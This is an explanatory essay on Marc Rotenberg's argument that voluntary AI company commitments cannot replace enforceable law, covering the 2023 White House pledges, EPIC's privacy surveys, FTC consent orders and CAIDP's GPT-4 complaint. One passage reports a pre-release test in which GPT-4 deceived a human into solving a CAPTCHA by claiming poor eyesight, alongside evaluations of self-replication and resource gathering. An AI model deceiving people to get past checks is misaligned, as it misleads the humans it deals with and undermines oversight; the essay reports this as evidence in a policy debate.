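# Marc Rotenberg on voluntary AI commitments and industry self-regulation

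## Who is Marc Rotenberg, and what have AI companies promised?

Marc Rotenberg is an American lawyer who founded and directs the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a nonprofit in Washington that presses governments to pass laws on artificial intelligence. He came to AI from privacy law. He argues that a company's promise to build AI safely cannot replace a rule that a court or public agency enforces. Large AI developers have made many such promises since 2023, the best known of them at the White House in July of that year.

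Rotenberg has taught information privacy law at Georgetown University since 1990, according to the American Law Institute's profile *Marc Rotenberg*. In 1994 he co-founded the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group that went to court, requested government records and lobbied on surveillance and consumer privacy. He led it until 2020. Georgetown Law credits him with more than 60 appearances before the US Congress and more than 100 amicus briefs (written arguments submitted to a court by outsiders to a lawsuit), including 30 to the Supreme Court.

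Marc Rotenberg founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) in 2020. It trains people for careers in AI policy, advises governments and publishes a yearly comparison of national AI policies, the *AI and Democratic Values Index*. In 2023 it filed a complaint about OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency.

Rotenberg has done much of his AI work in international bodies. CAIDP's *Commentaries*, a list of his writings and remarks, records that he was already calling for "algorithmic transparency" in 2014, at a forum of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies. He later sat on the OECD's expert group on AI and helped draft its AI Principles, which governments adopted in 2019. He also served on the expert committees that drafted the first international treaty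 on AI for the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union. The treaty binds the states that ratify it, whereas the principles are recommendations to governments and developers, and this difference matters in the dispute over company promises.

### One promise in three forms

Suppose a developer is about to release a new AI model, and people want to know that someone has tested it for dangerous behavior.

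The developer can make a voluntary commitment to do the testing, which is a public promise that carries no legal duty when the company makes it. The company chooses the tests, hires the testers and decides what result is good enough. If it skips the tests to meet a launch date, it may lose customers or staff, and newspapers may write about it, but no agency can order it to run the tests merely because it promised to.

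A public body can also recommend the testing. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that develops technical standards, published an AI Risk Management Framework that advises organizations to test AI systems before deployment and regularly afterwards. The framework is soft law, meaning principles, guidelines and standards that states or companies endorse but that nobody can enforce directly. Unlike a company's own promise, it comes from outside the company, so outsiders can judge several developers against the same text. A developer can ignore it without breaking the law, but it can become binding if a government buyer puts it into a contract or a legislature copies it into a statute.

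A legislature can also require the testing. The European Union's AI Act comes close to this. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is binding law, so a court or public agency can enforce it with orders, fines or damages. Developers may still run the required tests themselves.

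Writers draw these distinctions differently. Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy group, described the White House promises as "soft law" in ITIF's *Starting With Private Sector Commitments Will Help the US Strike the Right Balance on Managing AI Risks* (2023). They welcomed the promises because companies and officials can write and revise soft law much faster than Congress can pass a statute. Their term covers both a company's own pledge and a government standard, but separating the two makes it easier to see who wrote a rule and who can change it.

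American law can also hold companies to some promises after they make them. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and it allows the FTC to investigate and bring a case against a company that misleads consumers about its product. Many such cases end in a consent order, a settlement whose terms the agency can later enforce with financial penalties.

An AI company that advertises its safety testing and does none might therefore face a deception case. *Spilling the tea on AI accountability*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, applied this reasoning to the White House commitments. It argued that a public pledge is a representation in commerce, so the FTC and state authorities with similar powers can enforce it. It also treated the pledges as proof that industry self-regulation, in which companies write, apply and police their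 own rules, can work. The legal argument is sound but limited, because a deception case under Section 5 depends on a gap between what a company told the public and what it did. A company that promised little, or promised it vaguely, faces little risk of one.

### The White House commitments of 2023

On July 21, 2023, President Joe Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The administration's fact sheet for the day, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), presented the result as a critical step toward responsible AI. The full wording of the promises appeared in the White House's *Ensuring, Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). There are eight of them, under the headings of safety, security and trust:

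1. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find out how it can fail or be misused. The companies agreed to use both their own staff and outside experts, and to look closely at biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical equipment, models that copy themselves, and bias.
2. Sharing information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.
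3. Protecting unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, by limiting access to staff who need it and watching for insider threats.
4. Rewarding outsiders who find and report flaws, through bounties, contests or prizes.
5. Developing watermarks or other ways for users to recognize AI-generated audio and visual content.
6. Publishing reports on what each significant new model can and cannot do, including the safety evaluations. Developers commonly do this in a system card, a document describing a model's tests, known risks and safeguards.
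7. Giving priority to research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Building AI that helps with problems such as climate change and the early detection of cancer.

Some of these promises demand more than others. An auditor could check whether a company restricts access to its model weights or runs a bounty program. It is hard to see how any of the seven companies could have broken the eighth, which describes work they had commercial reasons to do anyway.

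Even the firmer promises leave much to the companies' discretion. In *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), the law firm WilmerHale reviewed each one and found no common set of tests for red-teaming, no precise standard for watermarks, and no rule on how often companies must publish their reports or how detailed these must be. The companies agreed to disclose their evaluations of dangerous capabilities only to the extent that disclosure would be responsible, which in practice left them to judge what was responsible.

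The promises about particular models were also narrow, covering only generative models more powerful overall than any already on the market. The White House listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of the most powerful existing models. So the red-teaming and reporting promises did not apply to the products people were using that summer.

The short and long versions of the testing promise also differ slightly. In the fact sheet, the companies commit to internal and external security testing "before their release". The detailed commitment calls for a red-teaming regime "for all major public releases" of models within scope, but doesn't repeat that the tests must come first. The intention is clear enough, because the introduction to the long version describes a duty to make products safe before offering them to the public. A lawyer drafting a statute would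 still have had to settle the timing and specify what happens when a model fails, which the companies' promises didn't cover.

No one explained how the government would enforce the promises, either. Matt O'Brien and Zeke Miller of the Associated Press reported that day that some of the commitments call for outside oversight but do not specify who will audit the technology or hold the companies to account. When NPR asked Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, about enforcement in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2023), he said the administration would use "every lever" it had, then added, "At the same time, we do need legislation." Rotenberg's former organization, EPIC, also wanted legislation. In EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), deputy director Caitriona Fitzgerald called for enforceable rules from Congress and federal regulators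 and said that voluntary commitments "are not enough when it comes to Big Tech". Rotenberg had left EPIC three years earlier, so the statement cannot be attributed to him.

The administration called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies said they intended to keep them in effect until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. WilmerHale noted that the commitments lacked any enforcement mechanism but still judged them the administration's most serious step yet toward a regulatory structure for AI.

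In September 2023 eight more companies made the commitments: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The group now included companies that sell chips, business software and data services as well as developers of large models. In its announcement, the White House called the commitments "an important bridge to government action" and said it was preparing an executive order and would continue to pursue legislation with both parties. In the July text, the companies had also tied how long their promises would last to the arrival of regulation. They gave no date for that and had no control over whether Congress would act.

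### From pledges to safety frameworks

The White House commitments did not specify what a company should do if its tests found something alarming. The industry's answer is the safety framework, a company's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a danger threshold.

Most frameworks work in roughly the same way. The company picks a few severe dangers, such as a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. For each danger, it describes a level of ability that would call for stronger precautions, and it tests models during development to see how close they are to that level. If a model reaches it, the company applies safeguards it set out in advance, such as tighter security around the weights or filters that block certain requests. Some frameworks also provide for delaying a release or halting development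 when the safeguards are not ready.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind issued its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. At an AI summit in Seoul that same month, companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia pledged to publish frameworks of their own and to say which risks they would treat as intolerable. The unsigned wiki page *Voluntary Industry Commitments* puts the number of companies at sixteen. Meta published its framework in February 2025.

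A good framework is more specific than anything in the White House text. It commits the company in advance to a particular response, which outsiders can later compare with what the company did. But these first frameworks were still self-regulation, because the company set the threshold, judged whether a model had crossed it, and could rewrite the policy afterwards.

### Rotenberg's claim

Rotenberg argues that voluntary commitments cannot replace legislation, because the public needs safeguards that do not depend on a company's continued willingness to honor them. That wording is reconstructed from texts he wrote with others. In December 2023, in The Hill's *The false choice holding up congressional action on AI*, Rotenberg and the student activist Okezue Bell welcomed Biden's new executive order on AI but argued that it would not be enough to rein in the systems that the largest technology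 companies were building. For that, they wrote, "we need Congress to act." Rotenberg, Hickok and Randolph (2025), in *Proposed Moratorium on US State AI Laws is Short-Sighted and Ill-Conceived*, added that large developers lobby against state laws because they prefer "a weak or delayed federal standard" to many strict ones. Neither article discusses the White House commitments, so applying the argument to them is an inference, though a small one, since anyone who finds a presidential order too weak is unlikely to be satisfied with a pledge. Rotenberg helped write the OECD's nonbinding texts, so he presumably sees some value in them, but he objects to treating such texts as a reason to delay legislation. Whether he is right depends partly on how companies behave when nobody can compel them, and partly on whether legislators and regulators would do any better.

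## Why does Rotenberg think promises cannot replace law?

Rotenberg's view of how companies behave when nobody can compel them goes back to the 1990s, when EPIC began counting the privacy policies on popular websites. His testimony, articles and press statements since then support an argument with four steps, though he does not set it out in this form:

1. AI companies have a financial interest in avoiding effective oversight.
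2. They know far more about the risks of their systems than the public does.
3. Companies that write and police their own rules tend to write weak ones, or to follow them patchily.
4. The public therefore needs standards that a public authority can enforce against a company that would rather not comply.

Rotenberg's claims about money and information appear most clearly in a 2024 article about OpenAI. The rest of his argument is older and comes from his work on privacy.

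His opinion of the July 2023 White House commitments is harder to establish, because there is no direct quotation from him about them. He was writing about AI policy at the time. CAIDP lists a letter to the New York Times, "Perils of A.I., and Limits on Its Development", dated three days after the White House event, which he signed with Merve Hickok, CAIDP's president, and Lorraine Kisselburgh, a frequent co-author. He also wrote posts in August and November for the blog of the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, and a response in Foreign Affairs to an essay by Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, whose company Inflection had made the commitments. The titles show an interest in Congress and in oversight, but not whether he welcomed, dismissed or ignored the commitments.

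### What the companies want and what they know

In June 2024 a group of mostly current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter about the lack of oversight of AI companies. Hickok, Rotenberg and Christabel Randolph, a law fellow at CAIDP, built their article *It's time for the FTC to act on ChatGPT*, published in The Hill, around the letter. They quoted the employees' warning that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would not be enough to change this. The employees also wrote that companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how serious the risks are.

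These are the employees' words, which the three used to support their own position. They went a little further than the letter did when they described more government oversight as "precisely what the dissident OpenAI employees are now urging". The signatories regretted the absence of government oversight, but they addressed their requests to the companies. They asked for new voluntary commitments to let staff criticize their employers and to set up anonymous channels for raising concerns.

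The article has a better example of the information problem. In July 2023 the New York Times reported that the FTC had opened an investigation of OpenAI. According to The Hill, the agency's request for documents raised copyright concerns that CAIDP had missed and that OpenAI had left out of its GPT-4 system card. A company decides what goes into a system card, and even a hostile reader may not notice what is missing, whereas an agency with legal powers can choose its own questions and demand the documents. The example is only modest evidence of concealment, though, because the copyright issue was already public: authors had begun suing OpenAI over it.

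The three authors also used the account of Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board when it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He returned to the job within days. In an interview, Toner said the board fired Altman because he had given it inaccurate information about safety mechanisms, had not cleared major product releases with it and had kept related investments confidential. OpenAI's board had unusual power on paper, because it controlled a nonprofit that controlled the business. If Toner is right, even the people who could dismiss the chief executive could not count on him for accurate information.

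The article gives only Toner's side of the dispute. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that a review by the law firm WilmerHale had found that the firing resulted from a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board, not from concerns about product safety. Both accounts include the loss of trust, which matters most for Rotenberg's argument because an internal check depends on what executives choose to tell the people doing the checking.

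None of this proves that a company will neglect safety. A developer whose model caused a disaster could lose its customers and face ruinous lawsuits, so it has selfish reasons to test carefully as well as to hurry. To argue that the reasons to hurry usually outweigh the others, Rotenberg needs evidence of what companies have done, and the longest record he has comes from the early web.

### Counting privacy policies

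In June 1997 EPIC's staff visited 100 of the most popular websites to see what each one collected and what it told visitors. Rotenberg described the result on Democracy Now! as a snapshot. EPIC's *Surfer Beware* (1997) reported that 49 of the sites collected personal information and only 17 had a privacy policy. Twenty-four sites used cookies, small files that let a site recognize a returning visitor, and none of them disclosed this. EPIC judged that no site met basic standards of privacy protection.

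Even so, EPIC did not yet ask for a law. It recommended that sites keep letting people browse anonymously and write clear policies. It also encouraged industry privacy-label schemes, as long as they were audited regularly.

By 1998 EPIC had changed its mind. In October 1997 the Direct Marketing Association, the main trade group for companies that sell through customer databases, had announced that it would require members to tell people how their data was used and let them opt out. The association argued that such efforts made privacy legislation unnecessary. For EPIC's *Surfer Beware II* (1998), researchers looked up 76 companies that had recently joined the association. Forty had websites, eight of those had any kind of privacy notice, and three of the notices met the association's own requirements. EPIC called this "a clear indication of the need for legislation".

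The study is weaker than that conclusion suggests. In the announcement EPIC quoted, the association gave its members until July 1, 1999 to comply, but EPIC did its survey in June 1998. Most of the new members had not yet acted, but they had not broken the rule, because the deadline was still a year away. EPIC also counted a link to a company's email address as a way of collecting personal information, and nine of the 40 sites had only that. The survey does show that the association's announcement had changed little after eight months, and that the association was admitting companies without first checking their policies.

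In December 1999, EPIC's third survey, *Surfer Beware III*, examined the 100 most popular shopping sites. It found that 82 of them had a privacy policy by then, but only 33 let customers see and correct their personal information, and only 21 appeared to limit its use to the original transaction. None satisfied all the Fair Information Practices, a set of principles about consent, access and limits on use that underlies many privacy laws. Twenty of the sites belonged to an industry self-regulation program.

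In a press release from EPIC (1999), Rotenberg himself said that "legally enforceable standards of privacy are necessary to ensure compliance" with those practices. He also said that consumers were more at risk than in 1997, because companies were building more extensive profiles of them. The surveys don't measure that change very well, since shopping sites, unlike news sites, need names and addresses. But the surveys do support his point that a posted policy may offer little protection.

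Government figures show the same gap between policies and protections, but also more progress than EPIC's reports do. In 1998 the FTC found that 92% of a random sample of commercial websites collected personal information and 14% disclosed anything about what they did with it. The survey tables in the agency's *Fair Information Practices in the Electronic Marketplace* show that by 2000, 88% of a random sample posted at least one privacy disclosure and 62% had a full privacy policy, as did 97% of the most popular sites. Companies made these changes with no general privacy statute in force.

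Companies had also made their promises while Congress was openly considering a law. At a July 1999 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Commerce's *Electronic Commerce* (1999), the subcommittee chairman, Billy Tauzin, asked whether "the threat of government regulation" might be enough to keep the industry moving. Tom Bliley, the full committee's chairman, warned against imposing "a static policy on a dynamic and constantly changing industry". Both men found a recent Georgetown University survey encouraging. Edward Markey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, drew the opposite conclusion from it, because fewer than 10% of the sites that collected personal data had policies covering notice, choice, access, security and a way to contact the company.

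The FTC opposed legislation at that hearing but recommended a privacy law the following year, as FindLaw's *FTC Reverses Course, Recommends Comprehensive Privacy Legislation; Senate Committee Expresses Interest* reported. Rotenberg was still asking for a federal privacy law in the Washington Post in 2022. If the threat of legislation produced the improvement, as Tauzin's question implied it could, the improvement depended on a threat that Congress never carried out.

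EPIC's preferred contrast to self-regulation was the Do-Not-Call Registry, an FTC list that lets people refuse telemarketing calls. Hoofnagle (2005), in *Privacy Self Regulation*, a report for EPIC, noted that it covered more than 80 million phone numbers. The registry is a good example of a simple government rule that many people used, but it is also an easy case, because telemarketers can check a number against the list and households notice when they are called.

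### The Facebook and Google orders

A broken promise can have legal consequences, as Rotenberg knows from experience. In December 2009 EPIC and other consumer groups complained to the FTC that Facebook had overridden its users' privacy settings and given outside apps access to their data. Facebook settled in November 2011. EPIC's *Facebook’s 2011 FTC Consent Order* lists seven allegations from the FTC's eight-count complaint, most of which were that Facebook had told its users one thing and done another. One was that it shared personal information with advertisers after promising not to.

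Rotenberg has spent much of his career getting regulators to punish companies for dropping their promises, so the claim that they can do so without penalty does not belong in his argument. The White House commitments could lead to the same kind of case, although *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, a law firm's commentary on them, conceded that words such as "developing" and "prioritizing" gave the companies room to maneuver. His record supports a narrower claim, that a promise protects people only as well as an agency enforces it.

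The consent order turned Facebook's broken promises into legal duties. Facebook could no longer misrepresent its privacy practices, and it had to get users' express consent before overriding their privacy preferences. When a user deleted an account, Facebook had to block access to the user's material within 30 days. It also had to run a comprehensive privacy program and hire outside auditors to certify the program every two years for 20 years. EPIC asked the FTC to make the audits public as far as possible, but the agency finalized the order in August 2012 without changing it.

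Google had accepted a similar order in 2011, after it used information from Gmail accounts to launch a social network called Buzz. That order also required a privacy program and 20 years of outside audits. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle charges that it had violated the order by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking cookies.

According to EPIC, the FTC did not charge Facebook with any violation between 2012 and 2018, despite numerous complaints. Newspapers then revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users, a figure later put at 87 million. Davies (2018) reports in *Facebook May Have Breached a 2011 Consent Agreement, FTC Says* that former FTC officials thought Facebook appeared to have breached the order. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, pointed out that Cambridge Analytica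 had gained access in 2014 and that the FTC acted only once the story was in the news.

PwC, the accounting firm Facebook hired for the audits, had given no warning. It approved Facebook's privacy program for the two years to February 2017, CPO Magazine reported. *What the FTC really needs to deal with Facebook*, a commentary from the IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, blamed the arrangement because Facebook chose and paid the auditor. The order was legally binding, but the audits it relied on had one of the main weaknesses of self-regulation.

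In March 2018, Rotenberg wrote in *How the FTC Could Have Prevented the Facebook Mess* that if the FTC's order "had been enforced, there would be no story." He also blamed Facebook for working to avoid compliance. He had some right to say so, because ten years earlier he had told Congress that apps on Facebook could collect information about a user's friends, which is how Cambridge Analytica got most of its data. But none of the terms in EPIC's summary of the order banned that kind of collection outright. The FTC would have had to show that Facebook had misled people about it or had overridden their settings without consent. Earlier enforcement might well have stopped the transfer, but the order's terms don't support Rotenberg's certainty that it would have.

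In July 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion. The settlement also required a privacy committee on the company's board, an independent assessor and a certification of compliance by the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, according to *After the FTC Fails to Fix Facebook* (2019). EPIC complained that the settlement required no meaningful changes to the practices that violated users' privacy. The new duties mostly concerned how Facebook would review its decisions about data and left its business of collecting that data intact, though EPIC's description was harsh given the several new layers of supervision.

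By 2024 Rotenberg viewed the two orders more favorably. In The Hill, he and his co-authors wrote that the orders had given the FTC legal authority over Google and Facebook and "helped improve business practices". This is hard to reconcile with his 2018 article unless the orders were valuable mainly for the authority they created. An order lets an agency fine a company for its next violation without starting from scratch, but the agency still has to notice the violation and be willing to act.

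People who accept this history disagree about the remedy. Public Knowledge wanted the FTC to have more staff, more money and the power to write privacy rules in advance. An essay published on TeachPrivacy defended the FTC as the right agency but argued for reforming it. Others, including Rotenberg, proposed a new regulator. In a 2019 comment that CAIDP reproduces, he called for comprehensive privacy legislation and a new agency to advocate for Americans' privacy.

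### Who should write the rules?

Rotenberg's texts support public authority over private companies more clearly than any particular division of labor between legislators and regulators. He often appeals to democratic government. In the New York Times in 2019 he urged the United States to work with other democracies to "establish red lines for certain A.I. applications", and in 2023 he and Okezue Bell asked Congress to act. But he has also spent years asking the FTC to act, and its commissioners are appointed, so he does not seem to argue that only elected representatives have the right to decide how much risk the public should bear.

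In 2026 Rotenberg published "Regulatory Inversion: When Private AI Governance Exceeds State Constraints" in the Journal of AI Law and Regulation. The title complicates the contrast between weak promises and strong laws, because a company whose own limits are stricter than the law's is an awkward case for anyone who wants the state to set the rules. Such a case means that a law's content matters as well as its force, but it doesn't refute his view, since a company can abandon a strict limit as easily as a lax one.

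### How far the privacy analogy goes

Samuel Levine, then head of consumer protection at the FTC, shared Rotenberg's view of the privacy record. In 2023 he called the decision some two decades earlier to support privacy self-regulation a mistake. He said that AI companies were now exploiting the data that firms had hoarded under it, so that "one self-regulatory failure is begetting another", as MediaPost's *Privacy Self-Regulation Not Working, FTC Consumer Protection Head Says* reported. Levine was describing how personal data directly links the two industries, and whether promises about safety testing will also fail is a separate question.

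The most obvious parallel is with privacy policies, which became normal on large websites between 1997 and 1999 while the protections in them stayed weak. System cards and safety frameworks could develop the same way, with every large developer publishing one and no outside standard for what it must contain.

Rotenberg's case is stronger for AI because it is much harder to check whether AI companies keep their promises. EPIC could survey 100 websites with a browser and a few days' work. Nobody outside an AI company can tell whether its staff ran a dangerous-capability test properly, or whether they left out an embarrassing result, unless the company lets them look or a law requires it to.

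EPIC knew what a good privacy policy looked like in the late 1990s because the OECD had published its privacy guidelines in 1980. In 2023 there was no comparable agreement on how to test an AI model for dangerous abilities or what result should block its release. Bliley's worry that a static policy would not suit a changing industry was a fairly weak reason to delay a law on access to personal data. It is a better reason to be careful about writing particular AI tests into a statute, but it doesn't count against requiring companies to disclose their results or admit outside inspectors.

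The companies' incentives differ too. A website that sold its customer list made money from a practice that a good privacy policy would have stopped. An AI developer doesn't make money when its model helps someone build a weapon, though it does gain by releasing the model sooner and spending less on tests. Its interests overlap with the public's more than they did in online advertising, so companies will probably behave better over catastrophic risks than they did over privacy. The privacy record is a much better guide to how developers will use personal data to train models, because they profit from the practice itself.

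EPIC's 1998 sample also included a mortgage lender, an opera website and many small firms that few journalists would have investigated. The seven famous companies that made their promises beside the president attract far more attention, so they have a stronger reason to appear to keep them.

The timing of enforcement matters most for the gravest risks. Facebook paid its fine five years after Cambridge Analytica got the data. A penalty that late can still discourage other companies from being careless with personal information, but it would be little use after an AI system had helped to cause mass deaths. Rotenberg's argument implies that such dangers require a regulator that can step in before release, whereas a deception case under Section 5 usually begins only after a company has released a product and misled people about it.

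## What did CAIDP ask governments to do instead?

On March 30, 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, CAIDP asked the FTC to stop the company from releasing more versions of the model. The 46-page complaint, *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023), called GPT-4 "biased, deceptive, and a risk to privacy and public safety". Rotenberg signed it as CAIDP's general counsel, along with Hickok and four researchers, so it states the organization's position and not only his.

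CAIDP filed its complaint almost four months before the White House event, so it was not responding to the commitments. But the complaint was about GPT-4, which the companies' later promises on testing and reporting did not cover.

CAIDP wanted the FTC to investigate OpenAI, find that the release of GPT-4 violated Section 5 and halt further commercial releases. It asked for assessment by people independent of the developer before any future release and throughout the product's life. It also asked for a public channel for reporting incidents and baseline standards for every company selling generative AI.

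### OpenAI's warnings as evidence

Much of CAIDP's evidence came from OpenAI's system card for GPT-4. OpenAI acknowledged there that the model could reproduce "harmful stereotypical and demeaning associations", lower the cost of some steps in a cyberattack and help identify private individuals when combined with outside data. It also described its safeguards as limited and brittle. CAIDP quoted these passages in its complaint and added that OpenAI released GPT-4 with full knowledge of the risks.

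The most telling passage describes OpenAI's worry that the launch would push rivals to hurry and lower their safety standards. The company asked expert forecasters what might help, and they predicted that waiting another six months and publicizing the model more quietly would reduce the pressure. OpenAI went ahead anyway, because the remedy was expensive and nobody could make the company adopt it.

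CAIDP's claim that nobody independent had assessed GPT-4 before its release needs qualifying. According to the system card, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to probe the model and gave early access to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested whether the model could gather resources and copy itself. One of CAIDP's examples, in which GPT-4 pretended to have poor eyesight so that a human would solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle websites use to keep out bots), came from those tests. Still, OpenAI chose the testers, and the center did not have the final version of the model and could not delay the release.

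Using a system card this way could also make companies less candid. If a company's admissions are used to argue for taking its product off the market, its lawyers will want the next system card to admit less. CAIDP's request for independent assessment would partly solve this problem, because the public would no longer depend on the developer to report its own product's faults.

### Soft law as a ground for enforcement

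Section 5 lets the FTC act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. When the FTC judges unfairness, it may also consider "established public policies". CAIDP used that phrase to bring in two sets of principles that no agency could enforce directly.

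The first was the OECD AI Principles, which the United States endorsed in 2019. Under these principles, AI systems should be robust, secure and safe, and the organizations behind them should be accountable for how they work. The second was the Universal Guidelines for AI, which their sponsors presented in 2018 at an international meeting of data protection commissioners in Brussels. Under the guidelines, an institution should deploy an AI system only after an adequate evaluation of its purpose, benefits and risks, and must shut the system down if humans can no longer control it.

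Under CAIDP's argument, the OECD principles would remain nonbinding, but the FTC could count a company's failure to follow them against it in an unfairness case. Rotenberg, who had helped draft the principles, saw this as a way to give them some legal force without waiting for Congress.

The statute limits this argument because the FTC may consider public policies alongside other evidence but may not use them as the primary basis for finding a practice unfair. CAIDP quotes this limit in a footnote, but its main text goes beyond the statute by saying the FTC is "expected to consider" such policies.

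The two documents also differ in standing, since governments adopted the OECD principles, while more than 300 experts and 70 organizations endorsed the Universal Guidelines. Randolph and Rotenberg (2024) later described the Guidelines in *The AI Red Line Challenge* as "one of our earlier governance initiatives". Collecting endorsements does not seem enough for advocates to turn their own guidelines into established public policy.

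CAIDP therefore still had to show substantial injury, and its complaint makes a stronger case for possible harms than for past ones. The clearest incident it cited was a fault that let some ChatGPT users see other people's chat histories. It also cited security researchers who had found criminals using OpenAI's tools to write malicious software. CAIDP said little about the benefits of GPT-4, which the FTC would have had to weigh against these harms.

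CAIDP also wanted the FTC to treat the model's false statements as deception, but OpenAI had told users that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but incorrect answers. CAIDP responded by citing FTC guidance, then ten days old, which said that merely warning customers about misuse was "hardly sufficient to deter bad actors". That guidance supports a complaint about fraud or malware more than one about factual errors that the chatbot's maker had warned users to expect.

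If the FTC had found a violation, it could have demanded strong remedies. CAIDP's web page *In the Matter of OPEN AI* (2023) cites settlements from 2021 and 2022 in which the agency made companies delete algorithms they had built with people's data. But those companies had allegedly misled users or improperly collected information from children. Stopping the sale of a general-purpose model because it lacked an independent assessment would have been a much bigger step.

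### Rotenberg and the pause letter

In an open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. News outlets reported on the letter the day before CAIDP filed its complaint. Rotenberg signed it, as did Elon Musk, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and more than a thousand others.

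In its complaint, CAIDP quotes the letter and describes it, not quite accurately, as a call to suspend further deployment of models such as GPT-4, which CAIDP says is "precisely the focus" of its own request. The letter was about training future models and would have left GPT-4 on the market. CAIDP wanted to stop commercial releases but did not ask the FTC to stop OpenAI from training a successor, so OpenAI could have complied with either request without complying with the other.

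The letter first asked the laboratories to pause voluntarily, which none of the leading ones did, and called for a government moratorium only if they did not pause quickly. CAIDP asked the FTC to make one of them stop. Hickok and Rotenberg had announced on March 20, before the letter came out, that they would ask the agency to "hit the pause button", so Rotenberg's signature on the letter is poor evidence that he expected the companies to restrain themselves.

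The FTC was also poorly suited to address some of the dangers that worried the letter's signatories, who had called for new regulators dedicated to AI. CAIDP conceded in its complaint that existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, lies outside the agency's authority.

### What became of the complaint

Anyone can ask the FTC to investigate a company, but the agency does not have to agree. On May 18, 2023, Christabel Randolph told the commissioners at a public meeting that CAIDP had not even received an acknowledgement. On July 10 CAIDP filed a supplement describing investigations of ChatGPT in other countries, including Italy, Canada and Japan. Rotenberg said in a statement that the FTC's silence raised concerns about its ability to deal with the AI industry.

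Three days later the Washington Post published a leaked civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena, that the FTC had sent to OpenAI. According to Akin Gump's *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Opens Investigation into OpenAI* (2023), the FTC was investigating whether OpenAI had engaged in "unfair or deceptive privacy or data security practices" or in deception about risks to consumers, "including reputational harm". Sam Altman called it "very disappointing" that the request began with a leak, but said OpenAI would cooperate and was confident it followed the law, Search Engine Journal reported.

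CAIDP says that the demand "closely traces" its complaint and supplement. Both cover privacy, safety and misleading output, and the FTC may well have drawn on the March filing. But any consumer protection inquiry into a chatbot would probably cover those subjects, and the complaint has no section on reputational harm. The July supplement probably didn't prompt the demand, because the FTC would have had at most three days to write a detailed document. Rothwell Figg's *FTC Launches Investigation into OpenAI* notes that OpenAI had also faced several class actions over privacy and intellectual property in the previous month. The evidence is consistent with CAIDP's claim that it prompted the investigation, but doesn't establish it.

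The inquiry also met resistance in Congress. In a September 2023 letter to FTC chair Lina Khan, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2023), a senator objected that the agency seemed ready to police AI aggressively without explicit authority from Congress. This objection is weak against an ordinary deception case, because Section 5 covers business in general and doesn't list technologies. It is stronger against CAIDP's goal of having the FTC decide when a new kind of product could go on sale.

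CAIDP filed a second, 37-page supplement in November 2023. Its summary says the filing draws attention to "OpenAI's failure to uphold commitments" but does not identify those commitments. They could include the promises OpenAI made to the White House that July, or older ones such as the principles in its charter, which the original complaint mentioned. The accusation therefore isn't evidence that OpenAI broke any particular White House commitment.

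In June 2024 Hickok, Randolph and Rotenberg complained in The Hill that there had been no word about the investigation since the previous July. They contrasted the FTC with Italy's data protection authority, which had reached a preliminary judgment against OpenAI within months. FTC investigations are normally confidential, as ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View* pointed out, so the silence does not prove that the FTC had stopped working, but outsiders could not tell a slow investigation from an abandoned one. That October EPIC (2024) filed its own complaint about OpenAI, again accusing the company of failing to meet "established public policy standards" for responsible AI.

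The 2023 investigation has no publicly known outcome. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a review of all FTC investigations begun under Biden, to make sure they did not unduly burden AI innovation. The plan did not name the OpenAI case.

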